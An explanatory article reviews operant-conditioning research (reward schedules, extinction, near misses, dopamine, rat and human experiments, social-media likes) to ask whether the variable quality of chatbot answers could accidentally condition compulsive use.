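# Unpredictable rewards and compulsive use: can AI assistants condition their users by accident?

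## Operant conditioning, reward schedules and AI assistants

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of an action change how often a person or animal repeats it. Psychologists worked out its rules mostly with cats, rats and pigeons, and later used them to explain why people keep playing slot machines. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely used, researchers and legislators have asked whether the same rules apply to the use of AI assistants, programs that answer requests in ordinary language.

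A user asks an assistant for a short wedding toast. The first version is stiff, so she presses the button for a new answer, and the second is no better. The third has a line that makes her laugh, and she keeps it. The next evening she wants a caption for a photograph and re-sends the request five times before she likes the result. The answers differ in quality, and nobody at the company that runs the assistant planned which ones would please her. To her, the pattern resembles a game of chance, because the same small action is rewarded at moments she cannot predict. Unpredictable rewards can make behaviour frequent and hard to stop. Could accidental rewards like these lead some people to use an assistant compulsively or become dependent on it?

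A resemblance to unpredictable reward schedules is not enough to show that AI assistants condition compulsive use. Good answers would have to act as rewards in the psychologist's sense, by making users resend prompts more often. Unpredictably good answers would have to increase use more than reliably good ones. The extra use would also have to do harm or go against the user's own intentions, since a person can use a tool constantly and be glad of it.

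### Learning from consequences

Thorndike (1911) gave the classic statement of the basic idea, which he called the law of effect, in *Animal Intelligence*. An animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Thorndike defined satisfaction by the animal's behavior rather than its feelings, as a state of affairs that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. Such a state need not be good for the animal, and his examples of potent satisfiers in humans include overeating and alcoholic intoxication. He also stressed that the reward must come soon after the response. A cat would quickly form the habit of turning a button that opened its box after one second, but would almost certainly never form it if the door took five hundred seconds to open. A chat assistant usually begins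 its reply within seconds, which is near the quick end of that range.

B. F. Skinner built an experimental science on this foundation but dropped the talk of satisfaction. His 1953 textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014) describes a hungry pigeon in a quiet box. The experimenter picks a height that the bird's head seldom reaches and opens a food tray whenever the head rises above it. Within a minute or two, the head seldom drops below that height. Food is the reinforcer here because it makes the action before it more frequent. This effect is all that defines a reinforcer, and the only way to test for it is to make the event depend on the action and count how often the action occurs. Finding out whether a witty answer reinforces re-sending therefore requires the same kind of test. Asking users is of limited help because, as Skinner warned, people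 may never notice what reinforces them.

A positive reinforcer, such as food or praise, strengthens the behaviour it follows, while a negative reinforcer, such as a loud noise, strengthens whatever behaviour came just before it stopped. (Everyday speech often uses "negative reinforcement" to mean punishment, which is a different process.) An assistant could reinforce in either way, by supplying a pleasing paragraph or by ending the unease of facing a blank page. Skinner classed attention, approval and affection as generalised reinforcers, which get their power from having accompanied many other rewards. He noted that a plain "That's right" can strengthen behaviour, and compliments in an assistant's reply might do the same.

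People can condition each other without planning to. Skinner's example is a busy mother who misses her child's quiet requests and replies only when he raises his voice, so he gets louder. She adapts to the new level, and then only still louder calls get her attention. She complains of the whining without realising that her replies produced it. The conditioning was accidental, but it still required her to reward loud calls consistently enough for the child's behaviour to move in one direction.

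When the reinforcer stops coming, the action declines, a process psychologists call extinction. Someone who has lost a fountain pen reaches less and less often into the pocket that used to hold it. Persistence is how long the action continues after the reinforcer stops. The decline may not be smooth. A pigeon that gets no food may turn from the key and flap its wings before it tries again, and a person with a stuck drawer may pound the desk. A user who irritably re-sends a message after several bad answers could be showing the same ordinary frustration. Extinction requires the person to act and get nothing, so a month without the app does not count as extinction. Skinner reported that pigeons still responded at length six years after their last reward.

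### Schedules of reward

A reinforcement schedule is the rule, planned or not, that links actions to rewards. Under continuous reinforcement, every action of the relevant kind is rewarded, as when pressing a working switch turns on a light. Under intermittent reinforcement, only some actions are rewarded. Much of ordinary life works this way. Friends do not always answer when we call, and good cooks sometimes make bad meals. Four intermittent schedules matter for the comparison with assistants.

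| Schedule | Rule | Everyday example | What acting more often does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | A reward follows every *n*th action | A fruit picker earns a payment for every tenth crate | Brings rewards sooner |
| Variable ratio | A reward follows a number of actions that varies around a set average | A tenant tries the four unmarked keys on a ring, in any order, each time she comes home | Brings rewards sooner |
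| Random ratio | Each action has the same fixed chance of reward | A gambler plays a slot machine | Brings rewards sooner, on average |
| Variable interval | A reward becomes available after a time that varies around a set average, and the next action collects it | Someone checks an inbox for a friend's reply | Changes little |

The last column marks the main division. Working faster earns more on a ratio schedule, but rewards on an interval schedule depend mostly on how much time has passed, so a person who checks the mail half as often still finds nearly as many letters. Lumen Learning's online textbook *Reinforcement Schedules* gives checking Facebook as its example of a variable interval schedule and gambling as its example of a variable ratio schedule. People who liken social media to slot machines may therefore be comparing two different schedules.

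Slot machines run on random ratios, although Skinner called them variable-ratio devices and many textbooks still do. John Haw (2008) explains this in *Random-ratio schedules of reinforcement*, and shows that the two schedules distribute rewards differently even when the average is the same. A variable-ratio schedule can average one reward per 2.5 actions through runs of one, two, three and four actions in mixed order. The tenant is in this situation, because her chance of success rises with each failure, from 1/4 on the first key to 1/3 on the second, 1/2 on the third and certainty on the fourth.

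On a random-ratio schedule with the same average, every action pays off with probability *p* = 1/2.5 = 0.4, whatever came before. The probability that the first reward arrives on exactly the *n*th try is

0.4 × 0.6^(*n*−1).

The first try now succeeds 40 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for the tenant. But about 13 per cent of runs (0.6⁴) have no reward in the first four tries, which can't happen with her key ring, and there is no limit to how long a run can last. When Haw placed 856 bets on a real machine that paid once in 2.56 plays on average, more than 35 per cent of first presses won. A gambler is wrong to feel that a win is due after ten losses, though the tenant would be right to feel that way after three wrong keys. It is less clear that this difference changes how people behave. Haw knew of only one published comparison in gambling, which had 20 students and could have detected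 only a very large effect.

The worry about assistants begins with a finding that Skinner reported in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), an article in *American Scientist*. Animals keep responding without food much longer after intermittent reinforcement than after continuous reinforcement.

### Engagement, habit, dependence and compulsive use

Heavy use, habit, dependence and compulsion are different conditions, though public debate tends to treat them as one. A high count of messages, minutes or return visits shows only engagement. A translator who sends an assistant two hundred requests in a working day is highly engaged, but one cannot tell from the count whether she could stop. In *About Behaviorism* (1974), Skinner remarked that the schedule behind gambling also affects people who prospect, do research or compose music, and that observers then usually speak of dedication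 rather than compulsion.

A habit is an action that its setting triggers and that continues even when the person no longer wants the result. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* describes a laboratory version, in which a rodent that has pressed a lever for food often enough will keep pressing when it is already full. A user who opens the assistant on sitting down at a desk, with nothing to ask, may have formed something similar, though it may take him only a few seconds a day.

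Dependence becomes apparent when the product is unavailable. A student who can no longer draft an essay during an outage depends on the assistant, and so does a lonely user who becomes distressed when a companion app shuts down. A user can become dependent without spending long hours with the product. Compulsive use, by contrast, continues against the user's own intentions and despite harm. This describes someone who meant to stop at midnight but re-sends requests until three and has begun to miss work, rather than someone who re-sends them until three because her novel is going well.

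Researchers have often blurred these distinctions too. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers used "dependence", "addiction", "compulsive use" and "reliance" interchangeably. According to the review, Frenkenberg and Hochman (2025) treated AI dependency as a recognised form of behavioural addiction, while Li and colleagues (2025) held that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. Questionnaires also mix these ideas. One that Long and colleagues (2025) used combines difficulty in stopping, the feeling that ChatGPT is like an intimate friend, and a preference for using it to find information. A high score on such a scale could reflect compulsive use, or it could partly reflect satisfaction with the product.

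Clinicians apply a stricter standard. The ICD-11, the current edition of the World Health Organization's (WHO) International Classification of Diseases, names only two addictive behaviour disorders, gambling disorder and gaming disorder, with residual codes for other and unspecified cases (*Disorders due to addictive behaviours*, Find-A-Code, 2025). For gaming disorder, WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* list impaired control over gaming, a growing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continuation or escalation despite negative consequences. The psychiatrist Naomi Fineberg, in her contribution to *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* (2020), says the same features make up addiction across the whole range of harmful behaviours. A diagnosis of gaming disorder also requires significant impairment in family life, work or another important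 area, normally over at least 12 months. WHO adds that only a small proportion of players seem to be affected.

These criteria include neither hours of use nor any reward schedule. Proving that an assistant rewards its users at random would therefore not prove that they are addicted, and a person could in principle meet the criteria with a product that rewards every use.

Chatbot addiction is not a recognised diagnosis. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) said it was far too early to add one to the ICD or to the DSM, the American diagnostic manual, because chatbots had been widely available for only three years and few systematic studies existed. It also urged clinicians to ask about chatbot use when a patient's symptoms appear or worsen. Whether some users are already addicted remains in dispute.

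### How a chat model learns and answers

The part of an assistant that writes the replies is a chat model, a very large mathematical function. Its weights, often many billions of numbers, determine what it produces from a given text. Developers set the weights by training. In the first stage, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make the correct continuations more likely. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts, so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. The criteria for a high score have their own bearing on compulsive use.

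A model's weights normally stay fixed during deployment, the period in which the public uses the trained model. Re-sending a request, clicking a thumbs-down or talking all night does not immediately change them, though the company may later use records of such conversations to train a new version. Assistants that remember a user's name or tastes usually do so by storing notes and adding them to the model's input, which does not change the weights either.

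A model with fixed weights can still give different answers to the same prompt. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose that "Dear" has a probability of 0.6 as the first word of the wedding toast and "Friends" a probability of 0.3. Most versions will open with "Dear", but many will not, and because each word changes the probabilities of those that follow, a different opening can lead to an entirely different toast. Always choosing the most likely word tends to produce flat, repetitive text, so developers have reason to sample even if they have no wish to keep users in suspense.

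Psychologists and AI developers both speak of reinforcement, and their uses of the word share a history. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* describes reinforcement learning, or learning by outcomes, as a discovery of early psychology that remains influential in behavioural science and AI research. In both fields, rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. In training, the learner is the model, and its reward is a numerical score that leads to a change in its weights, whereas in use the learner is the person, and her reward is an answer she likes, which changes what she does. When the third toast makes her laugh, the model's weights stay the same, so if the toast reinforced anything, it was her pressing the button.

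## Laboratory experiments with unpredictable rewards

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set a reward schedule exactly, keep other conditions constant and count what an animal or a person does. Psychologists have worked this way since the 1930s, first with rats and pigeons that earned food and later with people at simulated slot machines. Their experiments give good evidence that unpredictable rewards speed up responding, and that they can make an action continue after the rewards stop, though under conditions that textbooks tend to leave out. Few experiments have tested for compulsion, and in those, unpredictable schedules mostly did not produce it.

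### Fast responding and short pauses

Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner described the basic patterns in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957). An animal on a variable-ratio schedule responds at a high, steady rate and barely pauses after a reward. On a fixed-ratio schedule, it responds in bursts and rests after each reward. Later laboratories have relied on these patterns. *Strain-specific changes in nucleus accumbens transcriptome and motivation for palatable food reward*, a study of mice, describes random-ratio schedules as producing high, consistent rates of pressing, above those on fixed-ratio or interval schedules.

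The pauses make sense because a rat that has just earned food on a fixed ratio of 50 must press 49 times without reward before the press that brings food. On a random ratio with the same average, every press has a 1 in 50 chance of bringing food, so pressing right after eating is as likely to work as pressing at any other time. In *Impacts of Reward Schedules and a Dopamine Agonist on Dopamine Receptor Expression*, Laskowski (2022) compared these two schedules in rats. In both of her first two experiments, the random-ratio rats paused far less after eating. They also pressed faster, but that difference was statistically reliable only in the larger experiment, which had 26 rats.

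*Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) cites a study by Crossman and colleagues (1987) that found no difference between fixed, variable and random ratios in animals. It also cites more recent work in which random ratios sustained more behaviour than fixed ones, particularly when rewards were very rare.

Making rewards rarer raises the rate of response only up to a point, however. In *Modeling Gambling*, Armour and Bizo (2014) had students play a simulated slot machine on which each spin cost one pretend dollar and each win paid five. For five students, wins started at one every 2 spins on average and gradually became rarer, ending at one every 50. For another fifteen, wins started at one every 54 spins and became more frequent, ending at one every 2. The first group played fastest at around 8 spins per win and the second at around 18. Both played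 more slowly when wins were rarer or more frequent than that. The groups were small, nobody could win or lose real money, and the initial rise in the group of five could have been chance.

Armour and Bizo fitted these curves with a formula from Peter Killeen's Mathematical Principles of Reinforcement, a theory that had already worked well for animals:

*B* = (1/δ) × *n* / (*n* + (1 − β)/β) − *n*/*a*

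Here *B* is the number of responses per second and *n* is the average number of responses per reward. A response takes at least δ seconds, so 1/δ is the fastest possible rate. β is the share of a reward's strengthening effect that goes to the response just before it, and *a* is the number of seconds of responding that one reward supports.

When *n* is small, the player spends much of the time shortly before a reward on things other than pressing, such as enjoying the previous win, so pressing gets only part of the credit. As *n* grows, pressing gets more of the credit, and the first term rises towards 1/δ. But the second term also grows, because each reward has to support more responses. With made-up values of δ = 0.5 seconds, β = 0.4 and *a* = 60 seconds, the formula gives 1.1 responses a second at *n* = 2, a peak of about 1.6 near *n* = 12, and 1.1 again at *n* = 50. On this theory, someone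 who wanted the fastest play would avoid both constant rewards and very rare ones.

### Long runs without a reward

The slot-machine calculation works for any chance of reward *p*. The first reward comes on try *n* with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), after an average of 1/*p* tries. At *p* = 0.1 the average is ten tries. More than half of all rewards arrive within seven tries, but a few very long waits pull the average up. About 35 per cent of ten-try runs (0.9¹⁰) and 12 per cent of twenty-try runs contain no reward.

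The same lopsided pattern appears in real experiments. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* (Jones, Spencer and colleagues, 2024) used a random ratio with an average of 20 presses. In a sample of more than 1,000 trials, 62 per cent ended within 20 presses, while the longest took 178. Haw suspected that gamblers respond more to quick wins and long stretches without a win than to the average, because these are easier to notice.

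People and animals may keep responding in extinction simply because long runs without a reward also occurred before it began. If every press has always worked, a single failure shows that something has changed. If presses have worked one time in five, ten failures in a row will happen by chance 11 per cent of the time, so a player who meets such a run has little reason to conclude that the machine has stopped paying out. The table gives the same calculation for several schedules. Its last column shows how many failures in a row it takes for the probability of such a run to fall to 1 per cent or less.

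| Chance of reward on each try | Average tries per reward | Chance of ten failures in a row | Failures needed to suspect a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | less than 0.001% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3% | 13 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 11% | 21 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 35% | 44 |

Psychologists call the greater persistence after intermittent reward the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. *Resistance to Extinction*, a university textbook chapter, credits Mowrer and Jones with the idea behind the table, that the learner has to distinguish a period without rewards from the earlier period with them. The chapter also discusses two rival theories. In Abram Amsel's frustration hypothesis, the animal becomes frustrated when a try fails, and because the next try is sometimes rewarded, frustration becomes a cue to continue. In E. J. Capaldi's sequential hypothesis, the cue is the memory of failure,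 which an animal comes to treat as a sign that food is near because it has often received food right after a string of failures.

An animal might also notice the change from the time since its last reward, whether or not any tries had failed in between. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb compared this explanation with the others in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, and concluded that the effect depends on the animals having learned about failed tries, not on the rate of reward. This fits both Capaldi's hypothesis and the arithmetic above, and implies that a product that rewards people rarely but reliably should not produce the effect.

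### Persistence in people

James and colleagues tested the effect with 122 people, mostly young adults, on a simulated slot machine. On each trial a person could bet three pence or skip. For half the players the machine paid out on 70 per cent of spins and for the other half on 30 per cent, with an average prize of 20 pence. Some players waited three seconds between spins and others ten. Once a player had £10 in the bank, the machine stopped paying out, without warning, for the last 50 trials.

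Players bet more on the generous version while the machine still paid out. The regression that James and colleagues report implies that they bet on roughly nine trials in ten, compared with eight in ten on the stingy version. After the payouts stopped, players of the stingy version bet more. With the ten-second wait, the model predicts about 26 bets from them in the last 50 trials, compared with only about 6 from players of the generous version. With the three-second wait, it predicts about 19 and 8. More impulsive players also kept betting longer after the payouts stopped, according to the fuller of the two models of the extinction data.

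The experiment's design probably inflated the difference. Everyone played until they had won £10, which took roughly three times as many bets on the stingy machine, so those players had more practice as well as a lower win rate. Eighteen people also dropped out, 82 per cent of them from the slow, stingy condition, and the experimenters replaced them. The dropouts said that the session clashed with other commitments, and they did not differ measurably from those who stayed, but losing the busiest people may have left a more patient group.

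Both of James's machines paid at random, so none of this separates the effect of rare rewards from the effect of random ones. Hogarth and Villeval (2010), in *Intermittent Reinforcement and the Persistence of Behavior*, did separate them, using paid work instead of gambling. In a laboratory in Lyon, 210 people counted letters in nonsense paragraphs in two-minute periods. One group earned a point per correct answer in every period. Another earned three points per correct answer, but only in every third period. The last group also earned three points per correct answer in a third of the periods, but the computer chose those periods at random. The first fifteen periods were compulsory. After period 20, without warning, nobody earned anything more, and each further period cost a point to enter. The experimenters ended the task after period 35.

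| | Paid every period | Paid every third period | Paid a random third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left by period 20, while payment continued | 20% | 25% | 36% |
| Stayed to the end of period 35 | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| Average period of leaving | 23.2 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Average points earned, on a common scale | 37.3 | 33.4 | 35.7 |

Most people with continuous pay left soon after the payments stopped, and those who stayed put in less effort. Both groups with intermittent pay stayed longer and kept up their effort. Random pay made some people leave earlier and others stay longer. More than a third of that group quit before payments had stopped, perhaps because they mistook an ordinary run of unpaid periods for the end of payment, and a fifth had to be sent home after losing a point in every period since the twentieth.

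Randomness may have added less than the bottom of that distribution suggests. People with regular intermittent pay left slightly later on average than those with random pay, but the difference was not reliable, and only 36 people had the regular schedule. Those 36 seem not to have noticed the pattern, since they worked no harder after two unpaid periods, when the next one was certain to pay. The schedule may therefore have felt random to them. This experiment suggests that people stayed because they had got used to going unpaid.

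The fact that some participants stayed does not show that they were compulsive, meaning that they wanted to stop and could not. In Hogarth and Villeval's models, a person who rationally updates the odds of payment from the whole record so far also stays until period 35. The participants did not know that the rules had changed. Staying cost them money, but it required only a reasonable inference from misleading evidence.

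### When intermittent reward weakens the behaviour

Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, tested the claim that intermittent reward is the best way to get people to do something and found that it often fails. Textbook accounts often base this claim on persistence in extinction, meaning that people keep doing something after the rewards stop.

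In their first experiment, 24 students chose between two buttons 200 times. One button always gave 8 points. For the first hundred choices, the other gave an average of 9. Some students got exactly 9 from it every time, while the rest got 17 points half the time and 1 point the other half. For the last hundred choices, it gave everyone 1 point. While it was the better option, students with steady rewards chose it 92 per cent of the time and students with variable rewards only 68 per cent. After it became the worse option, the variable group persisted more, but still chose it only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the steady group. Over the whole session, variable rewards reduced use of the button from 48 to 36 per cent of choices.

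A second experiment, with 49 students, changed only the value of the safe button and found that the effect of variable reward depended on it. Variable reward again lowered total use of the other button, from 50 to 34 per cent, when the safe button gave 5 points, but raised it from 51 to 58 per cent when the safe button gave 2.

Hochman and Erev explain both results by supposing that people recall what happened the last few times they were in a similar position. Their model fits best when positions count as similar if the four most recent outcomes were the same. A student with steady pay never sees four bad payoffs in a row until the button has turned bad, so all his memories of that situation favor leaving. A student with variable pay has seen about six such runs in the first hundred choices, and some of them ended with a payoff of 17. In the first half, the same reliance on a few memories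 makes the variable button less attractive, because a small sample will sometimes contain mostly bad payoffs.

Field experiments also give mixed results. Hochman and Erev review work in which tree planters were less productive when bonuses came only some of the time, even when the intermittent bonuses were worth more on average. Hogarth and Villeval mention a bus company whose passengers rode more when about one in three got a token than when every passenger did. The planters may have been less productive because planting trees is hard work and slacking off is tempting. The bus result is harder to explain because it depends on how else the passengers could have travelled.

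This finding implies that erratic rewards drive away users who have a good alternative and keep those who have a poor one, so the same reward schedule could lower total use in one group and raise it in another.

### Near misses, lights and sounds

Slot machines pay at random, but they also produce near misses, such as two cherries and a lemon, which are losses that look almost like wins. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses might themselves act as rewards and keep people playing, and the idea has become a standard part of popular explanations of gambling.

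Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed the evidence that near misses make people gamble more and found it much weaker than its reputation. Near misses do change people's feelings, heart rate and brain activity, but few experiments had measured whether they make people play more. In one of the most cited, by Kassinove and Schare, near misses made up 15, 30 or 45 per cent of outcomes for different groups. The 30 per cent group played longest after wins stopped, averaging about 10 further bets against 6 and 7 for the others. But the spread within each group was larger than its average, so a few very persistent players could have produced the result.

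Another well-known experiment, by Côté and colleagues, is flawed because its near misses predicted wins. In the first phase, players saw twelve near misses and nine wins, and each win came directly after a near miss, so a near miss meant a 75 per cent chance of winning on the next spin. Anyone would keep playing with those odds, but a near miss on a real machine doesn't predict a win. Other researchers modelled the play of 36 people on casino roulette terminals and found no sign that near misses led to more bets or more time at the game.

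Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests, first in pigeons and then in people, comparing near misses with losses that looked nothing like a win. Neither species persisted more after near misses. A third experiment makes that result a little less convincing. Pigeons clearly responded to a picture that reliably came before food, but showing it did not make them work longer once food had stopped. This kind of test may therefore not be sensitive enough to detect a weaker effect from near misses.

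Winstanley Lab's *Rat Slot Machine (rSMT)* reports, by contrast, that rats, like people, appear susceptible to near misses. The disagreement depends largely on which lever is counted. In that laboratory's 2011 experiment, rats pressed one lever to start a trial and another to collect their winnings, and a mistaken attempt to collect cost them time. After a near miss they often tried to collect, as if they had won. But when rewards stopped, rats that had seen near misses kept pressing the starting lever, the equivalent of placing another bet, for no longer than rats that had not. So the rats seem to have mistaken near misses for wins, which is different from gambling more because of them.

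Sounds and lights have a clearer effect. Neuroscience News' *Music and Flashing Lights Turn Rats into Problem Gamblers* describes an experiment in which rats chose among four options that differed in the size and frequency of rewards and of penalties in the form of lost time. The best strategy was to take small rewards with small losses. For some rats, lights and sounds accompanied the wins. These rats chose the risky, losing options significantly more often, even though the odds were the same. The reward schedule alone cannot explain that difference, so a comparison of another product with a slot machine has to consider what accompanies the reward as well as its timing.

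### Dopamine and uncertain rewards

Many accounts of addictive technology are based on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that takes part in learning and motivation. Neuroscientists have found that dopamine cells respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the one it expected, which they call the reward prediction error. For a reward worth 1 that arrives with probability *p*, a well-trained animal expects *p*. A success then produces an error of 1 − *p*, and a failure an error of −*p*. If the reward is certain, there is no error for the cells to signal. If it is uncertain, the errors average out to zero over many trials, but their variance, a measure of how widely they spread, is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half.

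Laskowski cites an experiment in which Fiorillo and colleagues (2003) recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys. Before a possible reward, the cells' sustained firing was strongest when the chance of reward was 50 per cent, which is when uncertainty is greatest. She also cites Zald and colleagues (2004), who found that random-ratio rewards increased dopamine release in parts of the human brain. Some theorists have concluded that gambling becomes addictive because uncertain wins trigger more dopamine release than certain ones. Zack, St George and Clark (2020) hold a version of this view. They treat uncertainty of reward as the defining feature of gambling, and they argue that a theory of behavioural addiction should explain why gambling can become addictive while a warm bath, which is also pleasant, presumably cannot.

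Uncertainty may well be part of the answer, but the dopamine recordings do not establish this, because the monkeys were not addicted to anything. The cells fired while an animal waited for an ordinary reward, and the same presumably happens in a person watching a close football match. Other evidence is inconsistent. Rats that have learned to expect uncertain food react more strongly to amphetamine, a drug that acts on the dopamine system, which suggests that uncertainty had made the system more sensitive. Yet Laskowski lists several rodent studies in which poor decisions in gambling tasks were associated with weaker dopamine transmission.

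Brain cells can respond to the winning and losing parts of a gambling game in an animal that doesn't play compulsively. *Brain Cells in the Avian ‘Prefrontal Cortex’ Code for Features* reports such responses in pigeons on a task built like a slot machine, with four symbols that had to match. The birds won on 45.5 per cent of trials and had nothing to lose, so it always made sense for them to play. The paper notes that, unlike a pathological gambler, they never behaved irrationally.

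Patients with Parkinson's disease provide stronger evidence that dopamine matters. Some develop gambling problems for the first time after starting drugs that imitate dopamine, and Laskowski reports that pramipexole is associated with the highest rates of behavioural addiction. These patients had access to the same games before treatment, so something about the drug made them vulnerable. This suggests that unpredictable rewards may do serious harm only to people whose brains are susceptible.

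### Tests for compulsion

Laskowski's rat experiments are the most direct test of whether an unpredictable schedule can produce addiction by itself. She modelled them on earlier cocaine research, which had identified addicted rats by how they behaved when the drug became unavailable, harder to earn or painful to get. Her rats worked for food pellets. About half had to press exactly 50 times for each reward, and the others were on a random ratio schedule, which required 50 presses on average. The first experiment used 14 rats and lasted four weeks. The second used 26 and lasted six weeks, by the end of which each rat had pressed well over 200,000 times and earned roughly 4,700 rewards.

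She then looked for signs of addiction. Each session had included two ten-minute stretches in which a yellow light meant that no food was available. An addicted animal might be expected to keep pressing during these stretches, but over the six weeks the random-ratio rats did so no more than the others. Another test raised the number of presses needed for each new reward until the rat gave up. The random-ratio rats pressed faster as the requirement rose and held out a little longer, though the difference in how long they held out was not statistically reliable.

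In the most telling test, a foot shock came just before the food and grew stronger every three trials. The two groups gave up at almost the same point. The random-ratio rats also did not press more than the others after a five-day break or when they were already full. They slowed down slightly more than the others when full, whereas one would expect them to slow down less if unpredictable rewards had turned pressing into a habit.

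Following the cocaine research, Laskowski counted a rat as positive on a test if it scored in the top third. The three main tests measured how much rats pressed when no food was available, how long they kept working as food required more presses, and how much they endured shocks. More random-ratio than fixed-ratio rats were positive on at least one test, but the only rats positive on all three had been on the fixed ratio. The scoring limits what these counts can show about addiction, because it ranks rats against each other, and some would land in the top third even if none were addicted. The shock results are more informative because they compare the groups directly, and they show no difference between them.

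When Laskowski gave the rats pramipexole, they kept working longer as rewards required more work, and the increase was larger in rats on the random ratio. In a later experiment, both the random ratio and the drug increased pressing during the periods without food, so results on that test were mixed. Neither made rats accept more shocks in any of her experiments.

Rewards that become available after an unpredictable time may be more worrying than rewards that come after an unpredictable number of tries, as on a slot machine. Jones and colleagues trained rats to press for cocaine or food on either a random ratio schedule, which averaged 20 presses, or a random interval schedule, which averaged 60 seconds. The interval schedule is more like checking for a letter than gambling. The experimenters then gave the rats a brief shock on a random third of trials for four days. With cocaine, rats of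 both sexes kept up a larger share of their earlier number of trials on the interval schedule than on the ratio schedule. With food, the clearest difference was in females on the last day, and most males resisted the shocks on either schedule.

Jones and colleagues connect this with habit. On an interval schedule, extra presses earn little, so the animal is more likely to keep pressing out of habit. However, a rat on this schedule can also press much less and still collect most of its rewards, so its trial count may exaggerate its resistance to punishment. The researchers argued against that explanation because rats that had pressed a great deal beforehand were no more resistant to shocks than the others. Both schedules were unpredictable, so unpredictability itself cannot explain the difference.

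It is uncertain how far these results apply to people. A hungry rat risks nothing when a press fails, whereas a gambler pays for every spin, and six weeks is short compared with the years some people spend gambling. It would be unethical to train people for months to see whether they become addicted. The Pathways Model of Blaszczynski and Nower (2002), the best-known theory of how gambling disorder develops, gives conditioning by unpredictable wins a part in every case. But it describes two of its three groups of disordered gamblers as having had other difficulties first, such as depression, anxiety or marked impulsivity. In James's experiment, the more impulsive players were also slower to quit. The laboratory evidence supports the claim that unpredictable schedules increase responding and often make it persist longer after the rewards end, but experiments have yet to produce compulsive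 behaviour from such a schedule alone.

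## Evidence from social media and phones

Unlike a rat in an experimental box, which has little to do except press the lever, people with phones can talk to a friend or go to work, so their behaviour shows how digital rewards compete with the rest of life. Social media platforms also record when people post and how many likes each post gets, often over years. Researchers outside the companies don't control those rewards, so they have to infer their effect from the records or find a way to change them. There is good evidence that likes affect how soon people post again, and that many people use social media more than they would choose to, but almost nobody has tested whether unpredictability is the cause.

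### Likes and the timing of posts

Popular writers often describe social media as a Skinner box for people, after the boxes in which Skinner's pigeons worked for food. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested the comparison on more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. They treated posting like pressing a lever that is always available, and measured the wait between one post and the next. Animals that earn food at a higher rate wait less between presses, because they miss more food with each idle minute. By the same reasoning, people whose recent posts have earned many likes should post again sooner.

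The researchers turned this idea into a model that updates after every post. Suppose a user waits τ days and then publishes a photograph that earns *R* likes. The model calculates how good that outcome was, after costs:

δ = *R* − *C*/τ − *R̄* × τ

*C* is the effort of taking and uploading pictures, which counts for more when posts follow each other quickly. *R̄* is the rate of reward that the user has come to expect, so *R̄* × τ is the cost of the likes she missed while waiting. The result, δ, then changes both her pace and her expectations:

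new *P* = *P* + α × (τ − previous τ) × δ

new *R̄* = *R̄* + α × δ

*P* sets her typical wait, and α, between 0 and 1, is how fast she learns. If she waited longer than last time and the outcome was poor, the bracket is positive and δ is negative, so *P* falls and she tends to post sooner. If the longer wait turned out well, *P* rises. The model then draws her next wait at random from a distribution with mean e^(*P* − α*R̄*), so a higher expected reward rate also shortens the wait directly.

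A longer wait, τ, lowers one cost, *C*/τ, and raises the other, *R̄*τ. If the number of likes does not depend on the wait, the total cost is lowest when τ = √(*C*/*R̄*). With made-up values of *C* = 4 and *R̄* = 1, the best wait is two days. If the expected reward rate, *R̄*, rises to 4, the best wait falls to one day.

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to each person's posting record on Instagram and on three picture-sharing discussion forums. They then compared how long each person waited between posts when that person's estimated reward rate was high and when it was low.

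| Source of posts | People | Posts | How much shorter waits were at a high reward rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 2,039 | 851,946 | 18% |
| Men's fashion forum | 543 | 36,139 | 8% |
| Women's fashion forum | 773 | 36,434 | 16% |
| Gardening forum | 813 | 118,148 | 18% |

On Instagram the difference was about eight hours. The learning model described about 70 per cent of Instagram users better than a simpler model in which each person posts at a constant average pace. Across the four datasets, one group of users hardly responded to likes. Instagram users with many followers seemed to find each additional like less rewarding.

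Records of likes and posts can be misleading, because something else may increase both. When a gardener's roses bloom in June, she may post more often because she has more to show, and get more likes because her pictures are better. The researchers found that past likes helped predict how long a person would wait before posting again, even after accounting for that person's earlier waits, but a long flowering season could produce that pattern too.

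They therefore ran an experiment in which 176 online workers could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The likes seemed to come from other participants, but the experimenters controlled them. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between people. Participants waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. This is close to Skinner's own test of a reinforcer, because the likes depended on posting and people posted faster when they got more of them.

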